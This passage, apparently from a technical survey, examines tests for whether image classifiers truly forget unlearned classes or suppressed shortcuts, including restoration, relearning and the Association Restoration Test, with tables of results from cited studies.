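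## Restoration tests for classes a model was made to forget

A new decision layer can stop a network from using a shortcut that its features still encode. Similarly, a network made to forget a class can stop predicting it while its features still encode it, and researchers have tried harder to restore the suppressed behaviour in this setting than in work on shortcuts. Class unlearning aims to make a trained classifier behave as if it had never been trained on one of its classes, for example because the pictures were private. The surest way is to train a new network on only the remaining (retained) classes, but most methods avoid that much computation. Researchers usually consider a method successful if accuracy is near zero on the forgotten class and high on the retained ones.

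It is easy to reduce a classifier's accuracy on a class to zero without changing any of its features. For example, subtracting a large enough constant from the score for "bird" ensures that the classifier never answers "bird".

### Forgetting in the last layer alone

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of class unlearning works this way. They applied several methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, first updating the whole network and then only the decision layer. They also trained a linear probe and a nearest-centre probe on the features, using labelled images of all ten classes. The table shows accuracy in percent when the network had to forget one class. Every column except the last two gives accuracy on the forgotten class, and every column except the last is for networks updated as a whole.

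| | Classifier's own answers | Linear probe | Nearest centre | Retained classes | Retained classes, only decision layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | – |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 94.7 | – |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
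| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 91.8 | 94.5 |

Updating only the decision layer reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero with all five methods and preserved accuracy on the retained classes slightly better than updating the whole network. It worked a little less well when the network had to forget ten classes of CIFAR-100. With SalUn, the network then recognised 4.2% of the forgotten images, compared with 0.1% when the whole network was updated.

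Gao and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the decision layer's weights. In a network trained until it makes almost no errors, the weights for each class tend to point towards the average features of that class. They prove that raising the loss on the forgotten class reverses the direction of that class's weights in an idealised network whose average features stay fixed. Images from the forgotten class still cluster together, but the network now gives their own class a very low score.

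The retrained network was never trained on the forgotten class, yet a linear probe on its features correctly classified 77.4% of that class, more than after SCRUB or NegGrad+. When the forgotten class was one from CIFAR-100, the probe was more accurate on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original one (75.0%). Features learned from cats, dogs and frogs are also useful for recognising birds, and the probe itself is trained on labelled birds. A high probe score after unlearning therefore does not show that the network retains what it learned from the class.

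### Putting the class features back

*Suppression or Deletion* replaces the probe with a restoration test. The test uses a vision transformer with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a very large photograph collection, and further training on CIFAR-10. The class to forget is "bird". The procedure is:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one of the network's intermediate layers. This is a second network that rewrites the layer's activity as a long list of units, of which only a few (here 16) are active at once, and then reconstructs the activity from them.
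2. Find the units that respond to birds. A unit scores highly if it is usually active on bird pictures and rarely on others. The 20 highest-scoring units are kept.
3. Run each bird picture through both the original network and the unlearned one, and match up their units.
4. In the unlearned network, change the value of each bird unit using the formula below.
5. Turn the units back into layer activity, run the rest of the unlearned network and measure how often it answers "bird".

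The formula for a unit j is

new value = u_j + α(o_j − u_j)

where u_j is the unit's value in the unlearned network, o_j is its value in the original network, and α is 10.

In a preliminary check, switching off the chosen units in the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and changed its accuracy on the other classes by at most 0.24 points.

The table shows accuracy on birds in percent for nine of the twelve methods.

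| Method | Before restoration | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without birds | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 38.5 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 2.2 | 26.4 | 48.3 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
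| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

According to the study, EU-K, which resets and retrains some layers, actually deletes what the model learned about the forgotten classes. In its tests, classes forgotten using SSD, CF-K and Bad Teacher were much harder to restore than those forgotten using the other methods.

### Why the retrained network recovers too

The control, in the first row of the table, recovers almost completely. *Suppression or Deletion* attributes this to pretraining. The "retrained" network started from the ImageNet-21K checkpoint rather than from random weights, and ImageNet-21K includes many bird species. Training on the nine other classes may well have left the network's bird features in place.

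That is plausible, but it explains only part of the result. Pretraining could teach the network to represent birds, but not to connect them to the output labelled "bird". That output belongs to CIFAR-10, and the retrained network was never trained on an example for which that output was correct.

The other possibility is that the procedure supplies the missing information. The values o_j come from the original network, which can still classify birds and is run on the same image. The multiplier α then pushes the units well beyond their normal range. With α = 10, a unit whose value is 2 in the original network and 0.5 in the unlearned one is set to 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5. The restored units match the original network only when α is 1, although the study describes them as matching it.

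The earlier classifier with a core feature c and a shortcut s, where s = −c on conflicting examples, shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the test copies s from the original network with α = 10:

| State of the shortcut | Features | Weights | s after copying | Score on conflicting examples | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | (c, s) | (2, 1) | s + 10(s − s) = s | 2c − c = c | Nothing returns |
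| Deleted | (c, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 + 10(s − 0) = 10s | 2c − 10c = −8c | Shortcut returns |

The test gives the wrong result in both cases. If the shortcut is still there, the two networks agree, so the test has no difference to amplify and finds nothing. If the shortcut is gone, the test restores it and then detects it.

This may also account for EU-K's perfect result. EU-K resets only the last few layers, and CF-K fine-tunes only the last few. Earlier layers keep the original model's weights, including its bird features, so the formula would change nothing there. Whether this applies to layers 8 to 10 depends on how many layers the methods altered. But a network that kept its bird features and forgot in a later layer would score 0% after restoration on this test.

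The results do not show which explanation is right. A network trained from random weights on the nine other classes would have no inherited bird features, so restoring it to 99% would show that the procedure itself produces the recovery. The study does not include such a network or report restoring randomly chosen units.

Whichever explanation is right, the restored accuracies are not evidence that an unlearned network retains information from its training on birds, since a network never trained on birds does about as well. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, restoration at layer 8 raised accuracy on the forgotten class to 43.4% in the network retrained without that class, but to only 0.3% in the network unlearned with SCRUB.

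### Measuring the gap to a retrained network

Other audits treat the retrained network as the baseline and count only what exceeds it. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, train a linear probe to tell the forgotten class from the retained ones and define the forgetting gap as

gap = probe accuracy on the unlearned network − probe accuracy on the retrained network

In the setting studied, several organisations each hold part of every picture and exchange features, so anything readable in the features is exposed. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, a method called boundary unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe still reached 94.7%, compared with 79.2% on the retrained network. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only 4 points (86.8% against 82.8%). The retrained baseline shows that most of the CIFAR-10 score is what any network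 trained on the other nine classes would give. Without that baseline, both results would have looked like a failure to forget.

A small or negative gap can result from general damage to a network's features. This happened with UNSIR, which scored 13.3 points below the retrained network on CIFAR-10 but had only 23.3% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 89.7% after retraining. Running boundary unlearning for longer had a similar effect. After 20 passes over the data, the gap on CIFAR-10 was down to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the retained classes was 21.8%.

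Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, provide the clearest evidence that some information about the class survives. They averaged the features of five images of the forgotten class and measured how often other images of that class were closest to this average. On CIFAR-10, this was true of 93.2% of images after SalUn, 41.5% after retraining from scratch and 25.5% in a network with random weights. The retrained network had no pretraining to inherit features from, and the 52-point gap between it and SalUn is far larger than the variation between runs.

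On CIFAR-100, the same test recovered 25.5% of the forgotten class after both SalUn and retraining, but a linear probe recognised 92.5% of it after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining. Habbati and colleagues traced the disagreement to where in the network the forgetting happens. When they froze the last block and the decision layer so that only earlier layers changed, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. The five-image test then recovered 59.0% of the class on CIFAR-100, and the probe still recognised 92.2%. Updating the late layers shifts the class average enough to match retraining on the five-image test, but does not make the class harder to separate. Matching a retrained network on a single measure is therefore weak evidence of deletion.

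Their main experiment tests SalUn's central idea of updating only the half of the weights that matter most to the forgotten class. Updating a random half instead gave 93.9% on the five-image test, and updating all the weights gave 93.6%. The weights SalUn picks for one class overlap with those it picks for another about as much as with those it would pick for the retained data. Lu and Ji's A-SalUn uses the same selection step, so these results are a reason to doubt that the step helps much with shortcuts, although nobody has repeated the experiment for shortcuts.

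### What a restoration test needs

A better version of the bird experiment would need a reference network that has never learned the behaviour in question, in pretraining or otherwise, and that goes through the same procedure as the other networks. If the reference also shows the behaviour afterwards, the edit is too strong or brings in outside information. Reducing α until the reference stays at zero would at least allow differences between methods to appear.

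One reference network is not enough to judge small differences, because retraining with another random seed gives slightly different features. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten reference networks and compared networks using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of features have the same geometry. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while none of the seven unlearned networks they tested averaged above 0.63 against the retrained ones. This shows that the unlearned networks differ from retrained ones, but not that the difference is leftover knowledge.

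The edit should also use only what the network already contains. Lu and Ji restore links between label and attribute by multiplying a component of the network's own features by ten, which gives zero if mitigation has deleted that component. Copying values from the original network can bring back information that mitigation deleted.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that even an edit along a single direction can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Suppose that feature p differs between two images by Δ, but the next layer ignores it. Feature q strongly affects the next layer, but has the same value in both images. Neither feature contributes to the difference between the network's answers. Now copy the first image's position along the direction halfway between p and q, (1, 1)/√2, into the second image. This adds Δ/2 to both features. The change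 in q affects the output, so the direction appears to carry the information the network uses.

A simple check is to copy the whole layer as well. In the example, this changes p by Δ and leaves q unchanged, so the output stays the same. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this check to one of the earlier study's examples, in a language model. Copying along the misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, but copying the whole layer did not reduce it. The paper also points out that an edit along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two inputs, so limiting the size of edits does not rule out the problem.

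Finally, the test needs control edits of the same size as the real edit. Edits in random directions show whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer, but they are a lenient control because a random direction among hundreds or thousands of features is unlikely to affect any one class much. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) uses a stricter control, which writes values from the wrong scene into the chosen neurons, and scales the real and control edits down to equal size. The equivalent for birds would be to write values from another picture into the same 20 units.

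### Relearning tests

A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned network again and measures how quickly the behaviour returns, or how many examples it takes. If the network learns the class much faster than one never trained on it, some of the old knowledge probably survived.

Yong and colleagues gave each network five images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and counted the passes over the data until it recognised 90% of that class's test images. All the networks in the table except Amnesiac's reached 90% in at least some runs.

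| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than the retrained networks and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB appeared to relearn the class fastest, but its accuracy on the retained classes was zero, so it may have learned to give the same answer for every input. With three runs per method, the figures are rough.

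The retrained networks provide a baseline for interpreting these numbers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that relearning time usually has no reliable baseline, and that the new training may teach the forgotten material again. They instead made a language model forget a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the date of one event does not help in guessing the date of another, so any improvement on the held-out facts must come from information left in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried.

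A class is harder to split up this way, because one picture of a bird does help a model recognize the next. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) uses no real images for retraining. It generates random feature vectors and classifies them with the unlearned decision layer. The vectors classified most confidently keep their labels, and those classified least confidently get the label of the forgotten class. It then retrains the decision layer on these vectors and tests it on real images.

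On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy on the forgotten class from 1.1% to 96.2% after Bad Teacher, and from 8.4% to 80.9% after SalUn. After SCRUB it reached 33.2%, about the same as the 32.7% for a network retrained without the class. So after training on only random numbers, a network can correctly label a third of the images of a class it has never seen. Those images presumably fall in regions that the network doesn't firmly assign to any other class. Something similar could have happened in the bird experiment, where the retrained network also correctly named a class it had never learned to name.

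Bad Teacher almost completely resisted restoration with sparse autoencoders but was among the easiest methods to reverse here. The two studies used different networks (a pretrained transformer and a ResNet-18), so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to call a class deleted because one restoration test failed to recover it.

No relearning test of a shortcut in an image classifier appears to have been published. The nearest work is on social bias in language models. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) fine-tuned debiased models on ordinary tasks and measured their bias every 500 training steps. Bias rose on every task, but it also rose in models that had never been debiased. The study attributes the rise to biases in the task data, so the debiased models may have learned the bias anew rather than recovered it. Gender bias also returned when Orgad and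 colleagues fitted a new decision layer, but they used unbalanced data, so their result is ambiguous in the same way.

A relearning test for Waterbirds would need to separate these possibilities. One could take a mitigated network and several networks trained from the start on balanced backgrounds, fine-tune them all on the same few aligned images, and compare how fast each network's conflict shortcut rate rises. All of them would eventually learn the shortcut from these images, so only a faster rise in the mitigated network would suggest a leftover link.

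## The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji's Association Restoration Test (ART) checks for a suppressed shortcut without retraining. If amplifying the trace of the background in the features makes the classifier label many water birds in forests as land birds, the decision layer still gave the background some weight.

An earlier test of this kind comes from work on grammar. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the clause "that the officers love", so it has to agree with "skater". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, found the directions in BERT's features that encode whether a word is inside such a clause. They moved the verb's features to one side of the boundary or the other and ran the remaining layers as usual. Every layer encoded the boundary, but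 the edit affected the verb as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers. ART's edit is more limited because it only strengthens the background an image already has and never swaps it for another.

### Steps, settings and labelled data

ART needs two sets of images labelled with both class and attribute: audit data for setting up the test, and separate test images. Lu and Ji hold out some training images as audit data and split them in two, with every group in both parts. One part supplies the directions, and the other decides which directions to trust. The test then works as follows:

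1. Compute the average features μ_c of each class c and the average μ̄ of all the audit images. With two classes, the line through the two class averages is the label direction, and P is the projection onto it. With more classes, P projects onto the space spanned by all the differences μ_c − μ̄.
2. For each audit image in class c, take its difference from the class average and remove a share ρ of whatever lies along the label direction: h̃ = (I − ρP)(h − μ_c), where I leaves a vector unchanged.
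3. Within class c, subtract the average h̃ of the images with one attribute value from the average of those with the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is the attribute direction u_c.
4. Measure each image's position along this direction, u_c·h̃. If the two attribute groups have mean positions m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, their separation is T_c = |m₂ − m₁| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2).
5. Open the gate for class c if T_c is above τ and both groups have at least n_min audit images.
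6. For each test image whose true class has an open gate, compute h′ = h + β u_c (u_c·(h − μ_c)). Leave the other images as they are.
7. Feed h′ to the original decision layer, and compare worst-group accuracy and the conflict shortcut rate with their values before the edit.

The defaults are ρ = 0.5, τ = 0.5, n_min = 20 and β = 2. Steps 3 and 4 include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Setting β = 2 triples an image's distance from its class average along u_c.

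The gate is lenient, since a separation of 0.5 means that the best threshold would identify the attribute only 60% of the time if the positions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With a gate this lenient, it is essential to judge directions on separate images, because even with features of pure noise, a direction would show a separation of more than 14 on the images that produced it, given 20 images per group and 2,048 features.

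Like a probe, the test works within classes, because a direction computed from all images together would mix the background with the birds, and amplifying it would exaggerate both. *BiasFlow* describes this mixing problem for its own pooled measure.

### The effect on a linear decision layer

A linear decision layer with weights w gives an image the score w·h plus a constant. Replacing h with h′ while the gate is open gives

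new score = old score + β (w·u_c) (u_c·(h − μ_c))

The change equals the setting β times the decision layer's weight along the attribute direction times the image's distance from the class average along that direction (its residual).

In the two-feature classifier, with core feature c, shortcut s and four groups of equal size, the attribute direction is (0, 1) and the residual is s, so β = 2 triples the shortcut. On conflicting examples, where s = −c, the formula changes the score from c to c + 2 × 1 × (−c) = −c under weights (2, 1) and leaves it at 2c + 2 × 0 × (−c) = 2c under (2, 0). ART thus reveals that a classifier still uses the shortcut even when its margin is large enough to classify conflicting examples correctly. It cannot make a feature with zero weight affect the score, even if a probe can easily read that feature.

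For the same reason, a good ART result applies only to the current decision layer. ART does not measure the risk that fitting a new layer to biased data will lower worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.3% with its own decision layer and 40.7% after *BiasFlow* fitted a new one to the biased training data.

A simpler check, which follows from the formula, is to measure the gap in average score between the two backgrounds within a class. Without the label correction (ρ = 0), the weight along the attribute direction equals this gap divided by the distance between the two groups' average features. In the example, the gap is 2 for weights (2, 1) and zero for (2, 0). Computing the gap requires only the scores and the audit labels. ART also estimates how many answers would change if the shortcut were stronger.

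Lu and Ji found experimental evidence for the role of the weights. They froze the encoders of networks trained with A-NegGrad+, one of their adapted unlearning methods, and fitted new decision layers to a mixture of ordinary and amplified features. The table shows the conflict shortcut rate in percent before and after amplification.

| | Original decision layer | New decision layer |
|---|---|---|
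| Waterbirds | 49.6 → 86.5 | 28.5 → 23.3 |
| CelebA | 17.4 → 36.4 | 12.3 → 6.1 |
| SpuCoDogs | 26.8 → 61.2 | 20.6 → 24.8 |

The encoders had not changed, so the new weights must have caused the difference. The new layers passed the test but were not good classifiers. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on ordinary features fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.

### Removing the label direction

The correction ρ is intended to keep the core feature out of the attribute direction. Kumar and colleagues showed that an attribute direction can pick up core features correlated with the attribute. Working within a class reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. For example, if blond men tend to have darker hair than blond women, the gender direction among blond people will include hair colour, and amplifying it will make some blond men look dark-haired for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

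Removing the whole label direction causes a different problem, because in biased data that direction also contains the shortcut. If 95% of the two-feature examples are aligned, the class averages are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9), so the label direction weights s nearly as heavily as c. The table applies ART, with equally common classes and β = 2, to a conflicting example with c = 1 and s = −1, whose original score is 1 under weights (2, 1) and 2 under (2, 0).

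| ρ | Attribute direction | New score, weights (2, 1) | New score, weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | (−0.31, 0.95) | −0.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | (−0.67, 0.74) | 2.7 | 5.8 |

With ρ = 0, the test easily detects the suppressed shortcut. At the default ρ, it barely detects it, and with ρ = 1 it misses the shortcut and even makes the classifier look safer. The correction tilts the attribute direction away from the core feature, so amplifying that direction also strengthens the evidence for the correct class. This could explain why the conflict shortcut rate fell under ART after balanced retraining on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs.

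Lu and Ji's results on CelebA depend heavily on ρ. The mean drop in worst-group accuracy was 38.7 points with ρ = 0, 32.2 with ρ = 0.5 and 1.9 with ρ = 1. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports one likely reason, which is that the decision layer's weights tend to line up with the class averages late in training. If they lined up perfectly in a two-class classifier, the decision layer would give no weight to the attribute direction that remained after the label direction was removed, so no score would change, however heavily the classifier relied on the shortcut.

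The alignment is probably incomplete here, since Hill and colleagues found that features on Waterbirds and CelebA do not fully collapse onto the class averages during normal training. Even so, the 1.9 points are weak evidence about whether a shortcut remains. Some of the 38.7-point drop may come from exaggerated hair colour rather than the shortcut. Choosing ρ = 0.5 balances the two errors but does not separate them.

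Separate validation probes would provide a more direct check. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained such probes in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* to measure whether an edit to BERT's features changed the intended property and left another property alone. Every method they tested involved a tradeoff between these two aims. Lu and Ji did not run such a check, but one could do so for Waterbirds by training one probe for the background and another for the type of bird, both on balanced images that ART had not used. If amplification changed the bird probe's predictions, the attribute direction would contain some information about the type of bird.

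### Random and shuffled directions

Lu and Ji repeated the edit with other directions to test whether any disturbance of the features would have the same effect. The table gives the mean and then the largest drop in worst-group accuracy, in points. The shuffled direction comes from randomly reassigned attribute labels, apparently with the gate forced open.

| Direction amplified | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
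|---|---|---|---|
| ART's attribute direction | 16.5 / 28.2 | 32.2 / 47.8 | 28.3 / 45.8 |
| Shuffled attribute labels | 0.6 / 2.2 | 1.2 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.2 |
| Random direction | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| Random matched subspace | −0.1 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 1.1 | −0.1 / 0.4 |

The means cover six mitigation methods. Lu and Ji say the means exclude standard training and balanced retraining, but the figures match the individual scores only if JTT is also excluded.

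The random directions are a weak control because edits along them would have almost no effect whether or not the classifier used the shortcut. In a space of 2,048 features, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/45 of the vector's length. ART scales each edit by the image's residual along the direction, so the random edits are much smaller than the real ones. The decision layer's weight along a random direction is small by the same factor, so the score changes by about 1/2,000 of what it would if the direction lined up with both the residual and the weight.

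Shuffling the labels gives a better control, because the resulting directions still follow the images' natural variation. It can be too strict, however, because some shuffled directions closely resemble the real one. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction that changes how readily a language model agrees with its user. They made shuffled versions by randomly reversing the pairs of examples that define the direction. A quarter of these had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, while the cosines of random directions had a standard deviation of 0.014. Shuffled directions closer to the real one had larger effects, and the four whose effects exceeded the real direction's all had cosines above 0.80 with it.

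In ART, a shuffled direction with a cosine of 0.5 with the real direction should produce about a quarter of the real change in score, because the cosine affects both the weight and the residual. The shuffled directions changed worst-group accuracy far less than that, so most were probably not close to the real one. This is good evidence that ART responds to something tied to the attribute labels, which could be either the attribute itself (background or gender) or a core feature that varies with it.

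*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a stricter control, also for language models. It scales random directions until they disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. The real direction still had a much larger effect on the intended behaviour. For ART, one could scale the random edits until they changed the scores by the same average amount as the real ones, then compare which groups the new errors affected. This would require several random directions, because their effects can vary so much that using only one is misleading, as *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found for a language model.

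### Which measure is more specific

Lu and Ji also changed each part of the procedure in turn. Each cell gives the mean drop in worst-group accuracy, then the mean rise in the conflict shortcut rate, both in points.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ART | 16.5 / 35.5 | 32.2 / 17.6 | 28.3 / 25.2 |
| Attribute direction from all classes together | 11.5 / 20.0 | 20.5 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 11.5 |
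| Label direction instead | 18.0 / 2.5 | 24.0 / 1.5 | 28.0 / −1.0 |
| No gate | 21.0 / 29.0 | 36.0 / 16.0 | 30.0 / 20.0 |
| Predicted label instead of true label | 13.2 / 23.0 | 25.5 / 12.0 | 18.5 / 14.5 |

Amplifying the label direction lowers worst-group accuracy about as much as ART does but hardly raises the conflict shortcut rate. Accuracy can drop without a shortcut because amplification pushes hard images, which show the core feature weakly, into the wrong class. Suppose an image shows the core feature at a fraction k of the average strength for its class. Amplifying its distance from that average with β = 2 changes the strength to k + 2(k − 1) = 3k − 2, which is negative whenever k is below two thirds. A drop in worst-group accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a shortcut has returned, and the conflict shortcut rate is the more specific measure.

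However, this rate pools two groups that can differ greatly in size, so large changes in the smaller group may barely affect it. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the standard CelebA test set has 9,767 non-blond women and only 180 blond men. If the classifier's predictions for all the blond men went from right to wrong, the rate would rise by just 1.8 points. The label direction could therefore do serious harm to blond men despite its small effect on this rate. If Lu and Ji's test set has similar proportions, nearly all of ART's 17.6-point rise on CelebA must come from non-blond women whom the classifier now labels blond.

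Waterbirds has a milder version of the problem, with 2,255 land birds on water and 642 water birds on land. An 18-point loss among the water birds would add only 4 points to the rate, not far from the 2.5 points Lu and Ji observed. The comparison is most convincing on SpuCoDogs, assuming its two conflicting groups are the same size in the test set, as they are in training. A 28-point loss in one group would then add 14 points to the rate unless the other group improved, but the rate fell by one point.

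Worst-group accuracy also has little room to fall when it starts low. After standard training on Waterbirds it was 11.8%, so ART could lower it by at most 11.8 points. ART lowered it by 7.3 points while raising the conflict shortcut rate by 35.9 points. Reporting the accuracy of all four groups before and after the edit would avoid both problems. It would also help detect general damage, which should lower accuracy on aligned images too.

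With more than two classes, the type of error is more informative, because a damaged classifier could give many different wrong answers. Lu and Ji added date stamps to photographs of skin lesions, more often to melanomas than to other types, and estimated a stamp direction within each type. They counted how often classifiers labeled stamped photographs of other lesions as melanoma. Under ART, these errors increased for several methods but stayed largely stable for balanced retraining.

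### How far to amplify

The size of the effect depends heavily on β. On CelebA, the mean drop in worst-group accuracy rose from 4.2 points at β = 0.25 to 32.2 at β = 2, which is about 16 or 17 points per unit of β at both values. These figures give no reason to treat any one β as natural, and Lu and Ji chose 2 because it makes the differences between methods easy to measure. They count a drop of more than 15 points as substantial, but at this rate the mean drop on CelebA would be smaller than that for β under about 0.9.

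For any one image, the formula gives the β at which the classifier's prediction changes. Plotting accuracy against β would show how large β can get before each method's accuracy drops, whereas testing at a single β separates the methods at an arbitrary point.

Setting β to −1 removes an image's residual along the attribute direction. Removal is a more established test than amplification. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains that if removing some information hurts performance more than removing the same amount of random information, the model was using it. With weights (2, 1), removing a suppressed shortcut raises the score on conflicting examples from 1 to 2 but changes no answers. Amplifying the shortcut can change answers and so reveal it, which is a good reason for ART's design.

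The drawback is that amplified features may be unlike those of any photograph. ResNet-50's features are averages of non-negative numbers, but ART can push them below zero. When the audit data are as biased as the training data, ART also moves conflicting images much further than aligned ones, because the class average lies close to the aligned images. In the example with 95% aligned data and ρ = 0, s goes from −1 to −4.8 on a conflicting image but only from 1 to 1.2 on an aligned one.

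Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how unnatural features can mislead. In a small network they constructed, adding the difference between two class averages switches the answer from one class to the other. But for one of the two inputs, it does so only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class, so the edit reveals little about how the network normally decides. ART avoids this problem by editing the features just before the last layer, where the only remaining computation is a weighted sum.

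A large β can also represent an ordinary picture in which the core feature is weak. Tripling the shortcut has the same effect on the classifier's answers as cutting the core feature to a third of its strength, as might happen when reeds hide most of a bird. Whether such pictures will occur depends on where the classifier is used and cannot be determined from ART.

### True labels, closed gates and nonlinear shortcuts

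ART uses each test image's true label to choose the class average and the attribute direction, so it can audit a classifier but cannot run on unlabelled images. Using the predicted label instead reduced the mean drop in worst-group accuracy by a fifth on Waterbirds and CelebA and by a third on SpuCoDogs. Lu and Ji attribute the smaller drop to misclassified images, which get the direction for the wrong class. Most of the drop remained, so the effect does not depend on knowing the true label.

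A closed gate is harder to interpret because ART then leaves the images in that class unaltered, and the result looks the same as if the shortcut had not returned. The gate must have been closed for some methods and classes, since removing it changed the results on all three data sets, but Lu and Ji do not report which ones.

This is a practical concern in Waterbirds, where the rarest group, water birds on land, has only 56 training images. If the minimum of 20 applies to the part of the audit data that decides whether the gate opens, and the two parts are equal, then 40 of the 56 images must be held out, leaving 16 for training. If the minimum applies to both parts together, the direction could be estimated from as few as ten images from this group. If the gate closes for water birds, the group that the shortcut usually harms most goes untested. A class with a closed gate should count as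 untested, not as evidence of successful mitigation.

ART can also miss a shortcut that leaves the average features unchanged. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions computed from differences between averages have this limitation, and passes the features through a random nonlinear map before computing the directions. The limitation is less serious at the last layer than it would be for a probe, because a linear decision layer must give two backgrounds the same average score within a class if their average features in that class are the same.

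The background can still cause errors by spreading out the scores without changing their average. Suppose that water birds always score 1 on water, but score 3 or −1 equally often on land. The classifier misclassifies half the water birds on land, but the average is 1 on both backgrounds, so ART has no difference to amplify. Ordinary group accuracy would reveal this failure. If the two scores on land were 1.9 and 0.1, however, every answer would be right, and neither test would show that half of the land images were close to the boundary.

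Lu and Ji suggest extending the test to other layers and to nonlinear shortcuts. These extensions may have to be made together, because Canby and colleagues found that linear edits were more reliable in BERT's later layers and nonlinear edits in its early and middle layers. An edit to an earlier layer would also pass through more nonlinear layers before reaching the decision layer, which would again risk activating units that natural images don't activate.

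## How mitigation methods compare across the tests

Lu and Ji ran the same tests on nine training methods: standard training, balanced retraining, GroupDRO, DFR, JTT and the four adapted unlearning methods. The attribute stayed about equally readable after all seven methods they probed, so only accuracy and ART can distinguish the methods. The table shows the effect of amplifying the shortcut with ART. Each cell gives the drop in worst-group accuracy, then the rise in the conflict shortcut rate, both in points.

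| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.3 / 35.9 | 22.8 / 17.2 |
| Balanced retraining | 3.0 / −7.0 | 2.7 / 9.8 |
| GroupDRO | 8.7 / 17.6 | 23.7 / 12.3 |
| DFR | 9.2 / 38.2 | 24.5 / 15.6 |
| JTT | 7.1 / 18.0 | 26.8 / 18.4 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 28.2 / 37.0 | 35.7 / 19.0 |
| A-SCRUB | 19.9 / 38.4 | 32.8 / 19.8 |
| A-SalUn | 12.8 / 39.4 | 28.9 / 17.7 |
| A-SSD | 20.1 / 42.6 | 47.8 / 21.4 |

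All four unlearning methods lost more worst-group accuracy than GroupDRO, DFR or JTT on both data sets. Their conflict shortcut rates rose slightly more than the rate for standard training, but the difference was mostly within the variation between runs. Amplification therefore brought the shortcut back about as strongly as in a network trained without mitigation.

On CelebA, amplification reduced A-NegGrad+'s worst-group accuracy from 81.8%, which is respectable for a mitigation method, to 46.1%. An ordinary test would not have revealed this drop.

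### Waterbirds: the most stable method is not the most accurate

On Waterbirds, ranking four of the methods by accuracy gives a different order than ranking them by stability. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the drop as a share of the starting value.

| Method | Before amplification | After amplification | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
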